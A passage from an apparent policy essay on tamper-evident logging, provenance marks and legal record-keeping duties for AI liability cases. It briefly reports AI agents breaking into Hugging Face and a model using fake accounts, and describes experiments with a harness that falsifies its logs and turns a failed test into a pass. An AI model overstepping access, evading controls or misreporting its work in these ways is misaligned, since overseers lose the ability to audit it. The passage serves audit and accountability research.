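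| 4 | 6 May: the model goes live | 20f6 | e5d2 |

Suppose that after a lawsuit begins, someone at the company changes the 4% in entry 1 to 1%. The hash of entry 1 becomes b04d, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will see that entry 1 has changed.

The forger can hide this by putting b04d into entry 2, but that changes the hash of entry 2, so the forger must also correct entry 3 and then entry 4. A computer can do this in an instant, and the new chain is consistent but ends in, say, 3f88 instead of e5d2. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, acknowledges that when a privileged insider rewrites the whole log, only a comparison with something stored outside will reveal it. If the company had sent e5d2 to an outsider on 6 May, the mismatch with 3f88 would reveal the forgery.

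### Merkle trees and outside publication

To check one entry against the end of a hash chain, an outsider also needs every later entry, which could mean millions of other people's conversations. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. In the example, the software hashes 7c1e and a93b together to get, say, 51d0, and hashes 20f6 and e5d2 together to get 8ab7. It then hashes 51d0 and 8ab7 together to get the root, c46f.

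To prove that the tester's objection was in the log, the company hands over entry 2 and two hashes, 7c1e and 8ab7. The outsider hashes entry 2, combines the result with 7c1e, combines that result with 8ab7, and should get c46f. The outsider doesn't need to read any other entry. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries (about 2^20) takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

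The company then signs the root with a private key, a secret number that only it should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, so the company can't easily deny signing the root later. If it signs two different roots for the same day, anyone who sees both can tell that it keeps two versions of the log.

Lastly, the company publishes the signed root with an outside party. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that helps browsers detect fraudulent website certificates, already uses Merkle trees to protect billions of certificates.

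The outsider could be a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares these options and concludes that a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the two sides have not agreed in advance on a neutral party. In most lawsuits against AI companies, a reputable timestamping service would probably be enough. According to *Mandato* (2026), EU law presumes that a log checkpoint is intact if it carries a timestamp from a provider with the required official status.

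How often the company publishes a root matters more than where. If it publishes one every midnight and its chatbot causes serious harm at noon, the company has twelve hours to rewrite that day's entries. It could also deliberately delay a root, so someone outside the company has to check that each one appears on time.

These methods are compatible with privacy because the outsider holds only hashes. The system in *aiAuthZ* can erase the contents of an old entry and keep its hash, so the chain can still be verified. This lets a company delete a customer's data on request, but it also lets the company destroy text that a court would want to read and keep only proof that the text existed.

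### Forward security

Without further precautions, a hacker or dishonest employee who stole the key that protects the log could forge old entries as well as new ones. Forward security, which the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey applied to audit logs in 1999, protects the old entries.

The software changes the key at regular intervals, such as daily. Each day, it computes a new key by hashing the previous day's key, which it then destroys. A thief who steals Thursday's key can compute Friday's but not Wednesday's, because nobody knows how to reverse a hash. The thief therefore cannot forge entries from Wednesday or earlier, but anything written after the theft is suspect.

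This method protects a company from thieves better than it protects the public from the company, because the company could secretly keep Monday's key. Schneier and Kelsey's design gives the first key to a separate trusted machine, so that someone other than the logger can check the entries. But a company that kept a copy of that key could still forge the whole sequence, so outside publication is also necessary.

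### The cost of a tamper-evident log

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested a logging system for AI agents that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and publication on a blockchain. Its record of each action includes what the model proposed, what ran and who approved it. The record leaves out the model's written reasoning, which the UK AI Security Institute needed to understand Mythos 5's attack.

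Recording an event took about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes, compared with about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Publishing a root after every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If an agent takes one action a second, there would be 100 seconds between roots, during which someone could rewrite the latest entries. Cutting that gap to 10 seconds would raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23 per 100,000 events.

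The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone exposed changes at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed a change to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding the Merkle tree made that change detectable. When they created a second, internally consistent version of the log, only the published roots exposed it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly artificial data, with 38 events from real agents. They say that the system protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives them all. If the company loses the entries, a published root proves only that a log once existed.

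### When a record counts as saved

A computer may report that it has saved a record when the record is still only in its memory. A crash at that point would erase the record, so an agent could delete a customer's database and leave no trace. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, addresses this with signed receipts that identify each decision by its place in the log and show whether the computer had finished writing the record to disk.

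In the main test, on one Apple computer, issuing a receipt without waiting for the disk took about 142 microseconds, and the system handled 27,193 requests a second. Waiting for the disk raised the typical time to 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 242 requests a second. At that rate, a service with 10,000 requests a second would need more than 40 such machines.

A 16-millisecond delay is short compared with the seconds a model may spend deciding whether to send money or delete files. A company could therefore make an agent wait until the record is written to disk before it takes consequential actions like these, and accept a small risk of losing records of other actions. Companies approve new models so rarely that the delay doesn't matter for those records.

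The customer can also keep the receipt and use it to show that an entry existed if the company later produces a log without that entry. But the design has no outside witness, and Beshane acknowledges that whoever controls the signing key could maintain two versions of the history, restore an older copy of the log, or drop records before they go into a signed Merkle tree. The receipt does not prove that any particular model ran, either. An earlier paper on the same system reported performance that its released code could not reproduce, which is a reason to test this kind of software independently before courts rely on it.

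### Events that never reach the log

Suppose an agent must get a person's approval before it emails a document outside the company. It sends two emails with approval and a third without, and never logs the third. Its log is identical to that of an agent that sent only the two approved emails, so nobody can confirm from the log alone that the agent followed the rule. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this formally and shows that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the company's own entries do not help.

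A harness is the software that runs an agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai, Yang and colleagues examined in *Hearsay* (2026), the harness was the only writer of the log. They gave one harness a hash chain and then made it falsify its own records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified every time, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

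Records can also be incomplete when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a popular research harness, failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. It accepted only one call per reply, and when the model sent several, it rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

Careful reading is a poor defence against altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one of the best AI readers flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

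A hash chain cannot keep false entries out of a record. If a manager writes that all safety tests are complete when they are not, the chain preserves the false statement, but it also prevents the manager from softening it later. If someone discovers that tests were missing, the dated, signed entry is strong evidence of dishonesty.

### Numbered entries and a second record

Numbering every entry is the simplest precaution. If a log jumps from entry 4,016 to entry 4,018, an entry is missing. But numbering can't expose the omission of an event that never received a number, and a company that has published nothing could renumber the remaining entries to hide a deletion. Numbering is more useful when customers get receipts, because a customer who holds the receipt for entry 4,017 can show what the company removed.

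To find events that the company never logged, an investigator needs a second record that the company's own logging software did not write. Dai and colleagues made one by recording, from outside the harness, every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They then compared the two records automatically. Items found only in the outside record had been left out of the harness's log, and items found only in the harness's log had been invented or altered.

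In the fairest test, with the rules fixed beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers also built a harness that changed a failed software test into a pass, both in the log and in the messages it sent to the model, so that both sets of messages agreed. The outside record still exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it also included a code showing that the test program had failed.

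The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may be worse for agents that work for days. The method also cannot fully check the last result an agent receives from a tool if the agent never passes it to the model.

A second record can prove a violation more easily than it can prove good behaviour. In Zhao's worked example, a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. One such email in the mail server's records, with no match in a complete list of approvals, would refute this. To confirm the claim, an auditor would have to match every such email to an approval and be sure that none could leave by another route. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which they have not built, of running the recorder on secure hardware that can prove to outsiders that nobody has modified its software.

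### Who could hold the second record

Whoever ran the experiment controlled Dai and colleagues' outside record, so a dishonest operator could have rewritten it too. To test a more independent source, the team obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs. Every copy matched the outside record exactly.

In cases against deployers, the model provider may hold a second set of records. If a bank loses the logs of a chatbot that uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI may still have copies, unless it has deleted them. When OpenAI is the defendant, there is no separate model provider to hold copies. The company that rents it computers may have bills and network records, which could reveal a three-week training run or a large data transfer missing from OpenAI's own log. But these records would show little about what a model learned or told a user. If a developer runs its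 own data centres, no outside company holds even these records.

A developer could instead deposit copies of its logs with an independent custodian. Unlike publishing a root, this protects against loss as well as alteration. Tesla's missing crash data survived because the police had kept the car's computer. However, the custodian would hold millions of private conversations, making it an attractive target for hackers. Encryption reduces this risk. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive the keys to just those three. But if a court orders the company to hand over the master key for a batch, the recipient can read everything in that batch.

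Outside custody also fails if the custodian colludes with the company, for example by replacing an old root with a new one. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a developer's cloud provider may have its own reasons to protect the developer. Collusion over roots is fairly easy to prevent, because a root is so small that a company could send it to several unrelated witnesses for almost nothing. A forger would then have to corrupt them all. But extra witnesses can't stop a developer and an outside tester from agreeing not to record a failed test.

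### Whistleblowers

Some important events are never recorded on a computer. If an executive tells a manager by phone to ignore a test result, the only record of that instruction is in people's memories. Employees can also recognise that an entry is false, or tell an investigator which system to search.

Employees who know about a problem do not reliably come forward. At Cruise, many employees knew that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian, but the staff who met regulators did not mention it. A whistleblower without documents may also have no proof beyond their own word. Signed receipts could help. If every tester who logged an objection automatically got one, the company could not later deny that the objection existed, and the tester would not have to take confidential files to prove it.

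### Content metadata and watermarks

Some evidence is part of an AI system's output, so it leaves the company's control when the output does. In the French investigation of sexual deepfakes made with Grok, for example, a reliable mark in each image could help show which company's tool produced it, but identifying the user would still require the company's logs.

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, from an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Software or a camera attaches a signed statement to a file, with details such as what made the file, when, and how it was edited. The statement identifies the signer but does not prove that the picture is true, as the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) points out.

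Anyone can remove C2PA metadata by taking a screenshot, and most websites strip it from uploaded files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats the metadata as evidence when it is present but draws no conclusion from its absence. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) adds that missing metadata would be suspicious only if nearly all content carried it, including genuine photographs.

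Metadata that is present can mislead too. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that they could replace a file's timestamp without detection and change the location stored in a photo from a Google Pixel phone. A photographer showed that a Nikon camera would sign an AI-generated image as if the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's checking tools still accepted the signature, while another company's tool rejected it. An image from an Arizona government trial passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, though the file had not changed, and lawsuits often last longer than a year. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence, and their examples justify this.

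A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive after the metadata is gone. But detectors can also report a watermark that isn't there. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) found that the detectors for TrustMark, a family of image watermarks, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none. Checking for the exact code that a particular company embeds, instead of for any mark, greatly reduces these errors.

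Someone can also add a false mark to a genuine photograph to discredit it, which Young and colleagues call a "reversal" attack. They recommend using watermarks together with signed metadata, so that if someone strips the metadata from a file, the watermark can still lead back to the original signed statement.

Watermarks are much weaker for text than for images or sound, because paraphrasing can remove them and short passages contain too little text for reliable detection. The log of a harmful chatbot conversation is far better evidence than a watermark in its text.

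Companies now use both methods widely. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes the company's use of C2PA and Google's SynthID watermark on images. OpenAI began marking audio in July 2026 and text in the EU in October. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that these measures cover only OpenAI's own products. EU law now requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a way machines can detect, and since 2 December this has included systems that were on the market before August. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum accuracy, so a company can mark every image and the marks may still not be good enough for a court.

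### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier lets other computers link an AI agent's action, such as booking a flight or deleting a file, to the operator responsible for it, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A stronger version also includes a signed permission showing who authorised the agent and for what.

Even two good sets of records may not settle a case. In Zhao's example, the mail server shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal system, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the same account. A separate identifier for the agent would help to distinguish these possibilities.

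An identifier shows whose credentials the agent used, but not always who controlled it, because credentials can be stolen. Agents also pass tasks to other agents, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that systems rarely verify these chains cryptographically. A misbehaving agent may not use its identifier at all. For example, an accurate label on Mythos 5's official account would not have revealed who was behind its fake accounts.

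Standards for the technology are still being drafted. NIST, the US standards agency, began a project on agent identity in 2026, and a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, appeared in September. The draft usefully distinguishes a user clicking "yes" in a chat window from a separate server recording that the user granted permission. But its minimum log fields omit details such as the recipient of an email, so an agent could follow the draft and still leave an investigator unsure what the user had approved.

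### Proofs of training

A developer might say that it trained a model only on certain data, or that it removed dangerous material first. Today, an investigator would mostly have to trust the developer's files or repeat the training. A zero-knowledge proof of training could in principle show that a model came from particular data and a particular computation, without revealing the data or the model. It would not show that the data was lawful or that the developer had described it honestly.

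Such proofs require a prohibitive amount of computation for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step, even for a fairly small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years, and a frontier model is vastly larger. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such systems as prototypes.

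Liang and colleagues propose a method that takes less computation and proves only how a finished model performs, not how the developer trained it. The developer first commits to one exact version of the model, in a way that prevents a later substitution. An auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. The developer then proves the score without handing over the model. Producing the main parts of such a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This could stop a company from showing inspectors a safer model than the one it had committed to, but not from later giving customers a different one.

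A much simpler step that is already practical is for a developer to publish the hash of the complete model file with an outside witness on the day of release, and keep a copy of the file. If someone sues three years later, an investigator can confirm that the saved copy matches the published hash and then test the model.

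## Legal duties to keep and hand over records

A published hash is little use to an investigator if the company has deleted the file, which the law often allows. The European Union has the most detailed rules on what AI companies must keep, but the main rules do not apply yet, and the minimum period for keeping logs is much shorter than the time an injured person has to sue. American law requires less record-keeping in advance, but gives plaintiffs strong powers to demand whatever a company still has.

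### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies its strictest record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to choose job applicants, mark exams and rank emergency calls, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. A general chatbot is usually not high-risk, so these duties would not cover most conversations like those in the suits against OpenAI.

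The amended AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The logs must help people spot risks, notice major changes and monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by face recognition. Their logs must cover when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. For other systems, the provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) has considerable freedom to decide which events are relevant. It might be able to comply without recording the exact words that a lawsuit would depend on.

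Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so an authority could argue that six months is too short for a medical tool. But data protection law forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it.

The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system's release. This includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, which would help to show what the company knew. The provider must also document which managers and staff are responsible for each part of its compliance. *Article 18* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires each member state to decide how these documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt.

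When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the provider must report it to the national authorities. The provider normally has 15 days after learning of the incident, but ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has seriously failed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The provider may send an incomplete report first. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*).

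The provider must then investigate. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This should stop a company from quietly retraining a faulty model before anyone else can examine it. But the rule requires only a warning, and requiring the provider to save a copy of the original model would protect the evidence better.

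### What the 2026 amendments postponed

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed most of these duties. Logging, documentation and retention will become compulsory for uses such as hiring on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. Systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that wants to avoid keeping logs therefore has a reason to release its system early and avoid changing its design significantly.

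The article on serious incidents kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect yet.

Duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began on 2 August 2025 (Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*). These developers must write technical documentation for each model, keep it up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act presumes that a model may pose such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (*Catastrophic Liability*). Developers of such models must also document their attempts to make them misbehave, and track, document and report serious incidents.

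The Act sets no minimum period for keeping a general-purpose model's documentation, so a developer updating it could overwrite the version an investigator needed. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Neither the Act nor the code requires these companies to keep users' conversations. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release, so its duties may not apply to internal systems like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

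The July amendments gave the AI Office one useful new power. When the same company built both the model and the product, as with ChatGPT, the office can order it to keep all the data and documents needed to check whether it is obeying the Act. Officials can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its files during an inspection. They have five years from the end of an infringement to impose a penalty. But an order to keep data cannot recover anything the company deleted before the office learned of the problem.

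### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets officials punish companies, while the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation. It counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Products released earlier stay under the 1985 directive. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

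A claimant with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. This would help claimants when a defendant hands over documents in an unusable format, as Tesla did in Florida.

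The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving her case, she can instead show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused her injury, and the court must then presume it. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

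These rules make hiding a damaging log much less attractive. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If a company deleted its logs on schedule before anyone complained, the presumption for failing to disclose probably would not apply.

### Six months of logs and three years to sue

Under the directive, people have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. An imaginary case shows how badly this fits the minimum period for logs:

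| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | A company releases an AI tool that ranks emergency calls |
| 1 March 2028 | The tool ranks a woman's chest pain as minor, and the late ambulance leaves her with permanent heart damage |
| 1 September 2028 | The minimum period for keeping the logs of her call ends |
| 1 February 2029 | A review of late ambulances tells her that the tool was at fault |
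| 10 January 2038 | The duty to keep the technical documentation ends, as does the ten-year limit on claims |

She has until 1 February 2032 to sue. The company and the ambulance service could have deleted the logs five months before she learned of the fault, and three years and five months before her deadline.

The surviving technical documentation would show how the company had tested the tool, but not what she said on the phone or how the tool scored it. She could argue that the missing logs had made her case excessively difficult to prove, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely. No court has interpreted this rule yet.

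Companies can also take more than six months to discover problems themselves, as Anthropic did with one of its models' break-ins.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments.

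Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the law's clearest retention rule, but it does not require a company to keep every test result or internal objection behind the published summary.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.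 Few other laws cover unreleased models.

SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Bommasani and colleagues had favoured such protection. They had also recommended incident reporting, because even perfect safety rules would not prevent every harm.

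The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and such a company might prefer to risk the fine if it expected a report to lead to much larger lawsuits.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. It has no whistleblower protection of its own, though the state's general labour law protects many employees who report lawbreaking. The version the legislature first passed would have made developers keep detailed test records for as long as they offered a model and for five years afterwards. Those records would have been more useful to an investigator than a published framework, but the final law appears to have dropped the requirement.

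### Discovery and destroyed evidence

American plaintiffs rely less on these statutes than on discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Discovery can reach emails, chat messages, test results and drafts that no regulator asked the company to write. However, a judge can refuse demands that are out of proportion to the case, and confidential communications with lawyers are generally off limits.

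A company must start preserving evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Before then, it can usually follow its normal deletion schedule. A developer that learns of a death linked to its chatbot should therefore save that user's conversations at once, but it may have no reason to save those of a fraud victim it has never heard of.

Under the federal rules, if a company loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence can't be replaced, a judge can order whatever is needed to repair any harm to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest sanctions only on proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. These sanctions include telling the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, and deciding the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a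 maximum sentence of 20 years.

Intent is hard to prove, which is why Tesla had to pay only some of the plaintiffs' costs in the Key Largo case. Google received a harsher sanction in an antitrust case brought by the games company Epic. It had automatically deleted many internal chats after 24 hours unless employees chose to save them, even when it had a duty to preserve evidence. In 2023 the judge told the jury it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found against the company. But judges in two other antitrust cases criticised the same practice without imposing a similar sanction.

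Discovery gives careless companies a reason to write less. These rules don't require managers to put their worries about a launch in writing, so they can raise them in person instead. Managers can also copy a lawyer into sensitive discussions in the hope of making them confidential, although that alone does not protect an ordinary business conversation.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The biggest conflict so far between users' privacy and the need to keep evidence arose in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, which users' conversations could help show. When a user deleted a conversation, OpenAI normally erased it within 30 days. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete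 their conversations.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order affected hundreds of millions of people who were not involved in the case, including people who had deleted conversations about their health or marriages. OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed, but a district judge upheld it in June. The company said it kept the logs in a separate system, which only a small legal and security team could open, and that the order did not affect its Enterprise customers.

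The two sides later agreed to end the order. As of 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to save most newly deleted conversations, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

OpenAI and the publishers then fought over how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI had tens of billions of logs and had proposed a sample of 20 million, but it later offered only the conversations in that sample that seemed relevant to the publishers' works. It said more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample after removing identifying details, and the district judge upheld this in January 2026. A court order restricted who could see the logs and what they could do with them. Even so, people often type their names, jobs and illnesses into a chatbot, and software may not remove all of these details.

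The courts were right to treat keeping the logs and reading them as separate questions. A locked archive is a security risk, but it intrudes much less than letting the other side's lawyers read everything. The original order was still broader than necessary, because the publishers needed only a good random sample that included deleted conversations to estimate how often ChatGPT copied articles. OpenAI could have started saving one in May.

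A sample would be almost useless in a case about one person's death, because the family needs that person's conversations. The company can save those without keeping anyone else's if somebody warns it in time. The difficult cases are the ones where nobody discovers the harm until after the normal deletion date.

### Longer retention in safer hands

A legislature could require AI companies to keep logs under seal until the deadline for victims to sue has passed. The company would encrypt the logs, an outside custodian would hold the keys, and only a court or regulator could have the logs opened. Tamper-evident logging would let everyone check that the contents had not changed.

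A ten-year archive of every chatbot conversation could do serious harm if hackers stole it, and the public would have good reason to object. A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. It could require companies to keep complete logs from high-risk systems for at least three and a half years, which would cover most claims in which the victim finds out about the harm within six months. For general chatbots, companies could keep full conversations for the same period only when a user complains or the company's own monitoring flags a danger, with the rest deleted on the normal schedule. Companies might then set their monitors to flag less, so an outside auditor would need to test those monitors.

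Keeping these logs longer should do little to discourage people from writing things down, because software creates the logs automatically. But it would give companies a reason to log less detail, unless the law also specified what a log must contain. Keeping employees' messages longer would be riskier, since people who expect a jury to read their messages in eight years may write with that jury in mind.

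### Presumptions when records are missing

The EU's presumption could also apply when a company lacks records that the law required it to keep. Suppose a victim claims $100 million from a careless developer. She has a 75% chance of winning with the records and only a 20% chance without them, so losing them saves the company $55 million on average. If the court would presume a defect whenever required records were missing, and this raised her chance to 80%, the company would instead save an average of $5 million by keeping them. A careful developer, whose records would cut her chance to 10%, would save $70 million by keeping them.

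A presumption has to be strong to work. If it raised the victim's chance only to 50%, the careless company would still save $25 million by having no records. It should also apply without proof of intent, since a company can easily blame missing records on a software error. Some honest companies will then lose cases because a real software error left them without records. Letting them rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as a customer's copy or a backup, would reduce that unfairness and encourage them to make backups.

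Of the remedies, this one is best at getting companies to create specific records, such as signed test results and release approvals. But it doesn't cover records that no law lists, or ensure that companies write the required ones candidly. A company could file a release approval on time that said only "risks considered". *Catastrophic Liability* describes a similar problem in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". It recommends that AI developers document the trade-offs they made and their reasons, which would at least make an empty form easier to recognise.

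### Protected safety investigations

Aviation encourages candour by partly separating the search for causes from the search for someone to blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and nobody can use its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though plaintiffs can use its investigators' factual reports. People report less serious problems to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

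The same approach would give AI companies less reason to avoid investigating their products. In the earlier chatbot example, investigating and fixing a fault doubled the company's expected liability from $300 million to $600 million. If the victims could not use the company's findings, their chance of winning claims for past harm would stay at 20%, and the company would expect to pay only $100 million after fixing the fault. Even if the original logs raised that chance to 40%, the company would expect to pay $200 million, which is still less than the $300 million it would expect to pay if it did not investigate.

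Keeping an investigation's findings out of court would cause some victims who deserve compensation to lose their cases. The best compromise is to protect interviews and analysis made for the investigation but leave logs, test results and earlier emails open to discovery. Engineers could then speak frankly after an accident, and a jury could still see any warnings they had written before it. However, this would not make anyone more willing to write such warnings.

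Companies would also be tempted to call every awkward document part of a safety investigation. This is less of a problem in aviation because a government body leads the investigation and can demand the aircraft's recorders, but the United States has no equivalent for AI. Until it does, the law should protect an AI company's internal findings only if the company promptly reports the incident, gives an independent investigator the original records, and warns other developers whose systems may have the same fault.
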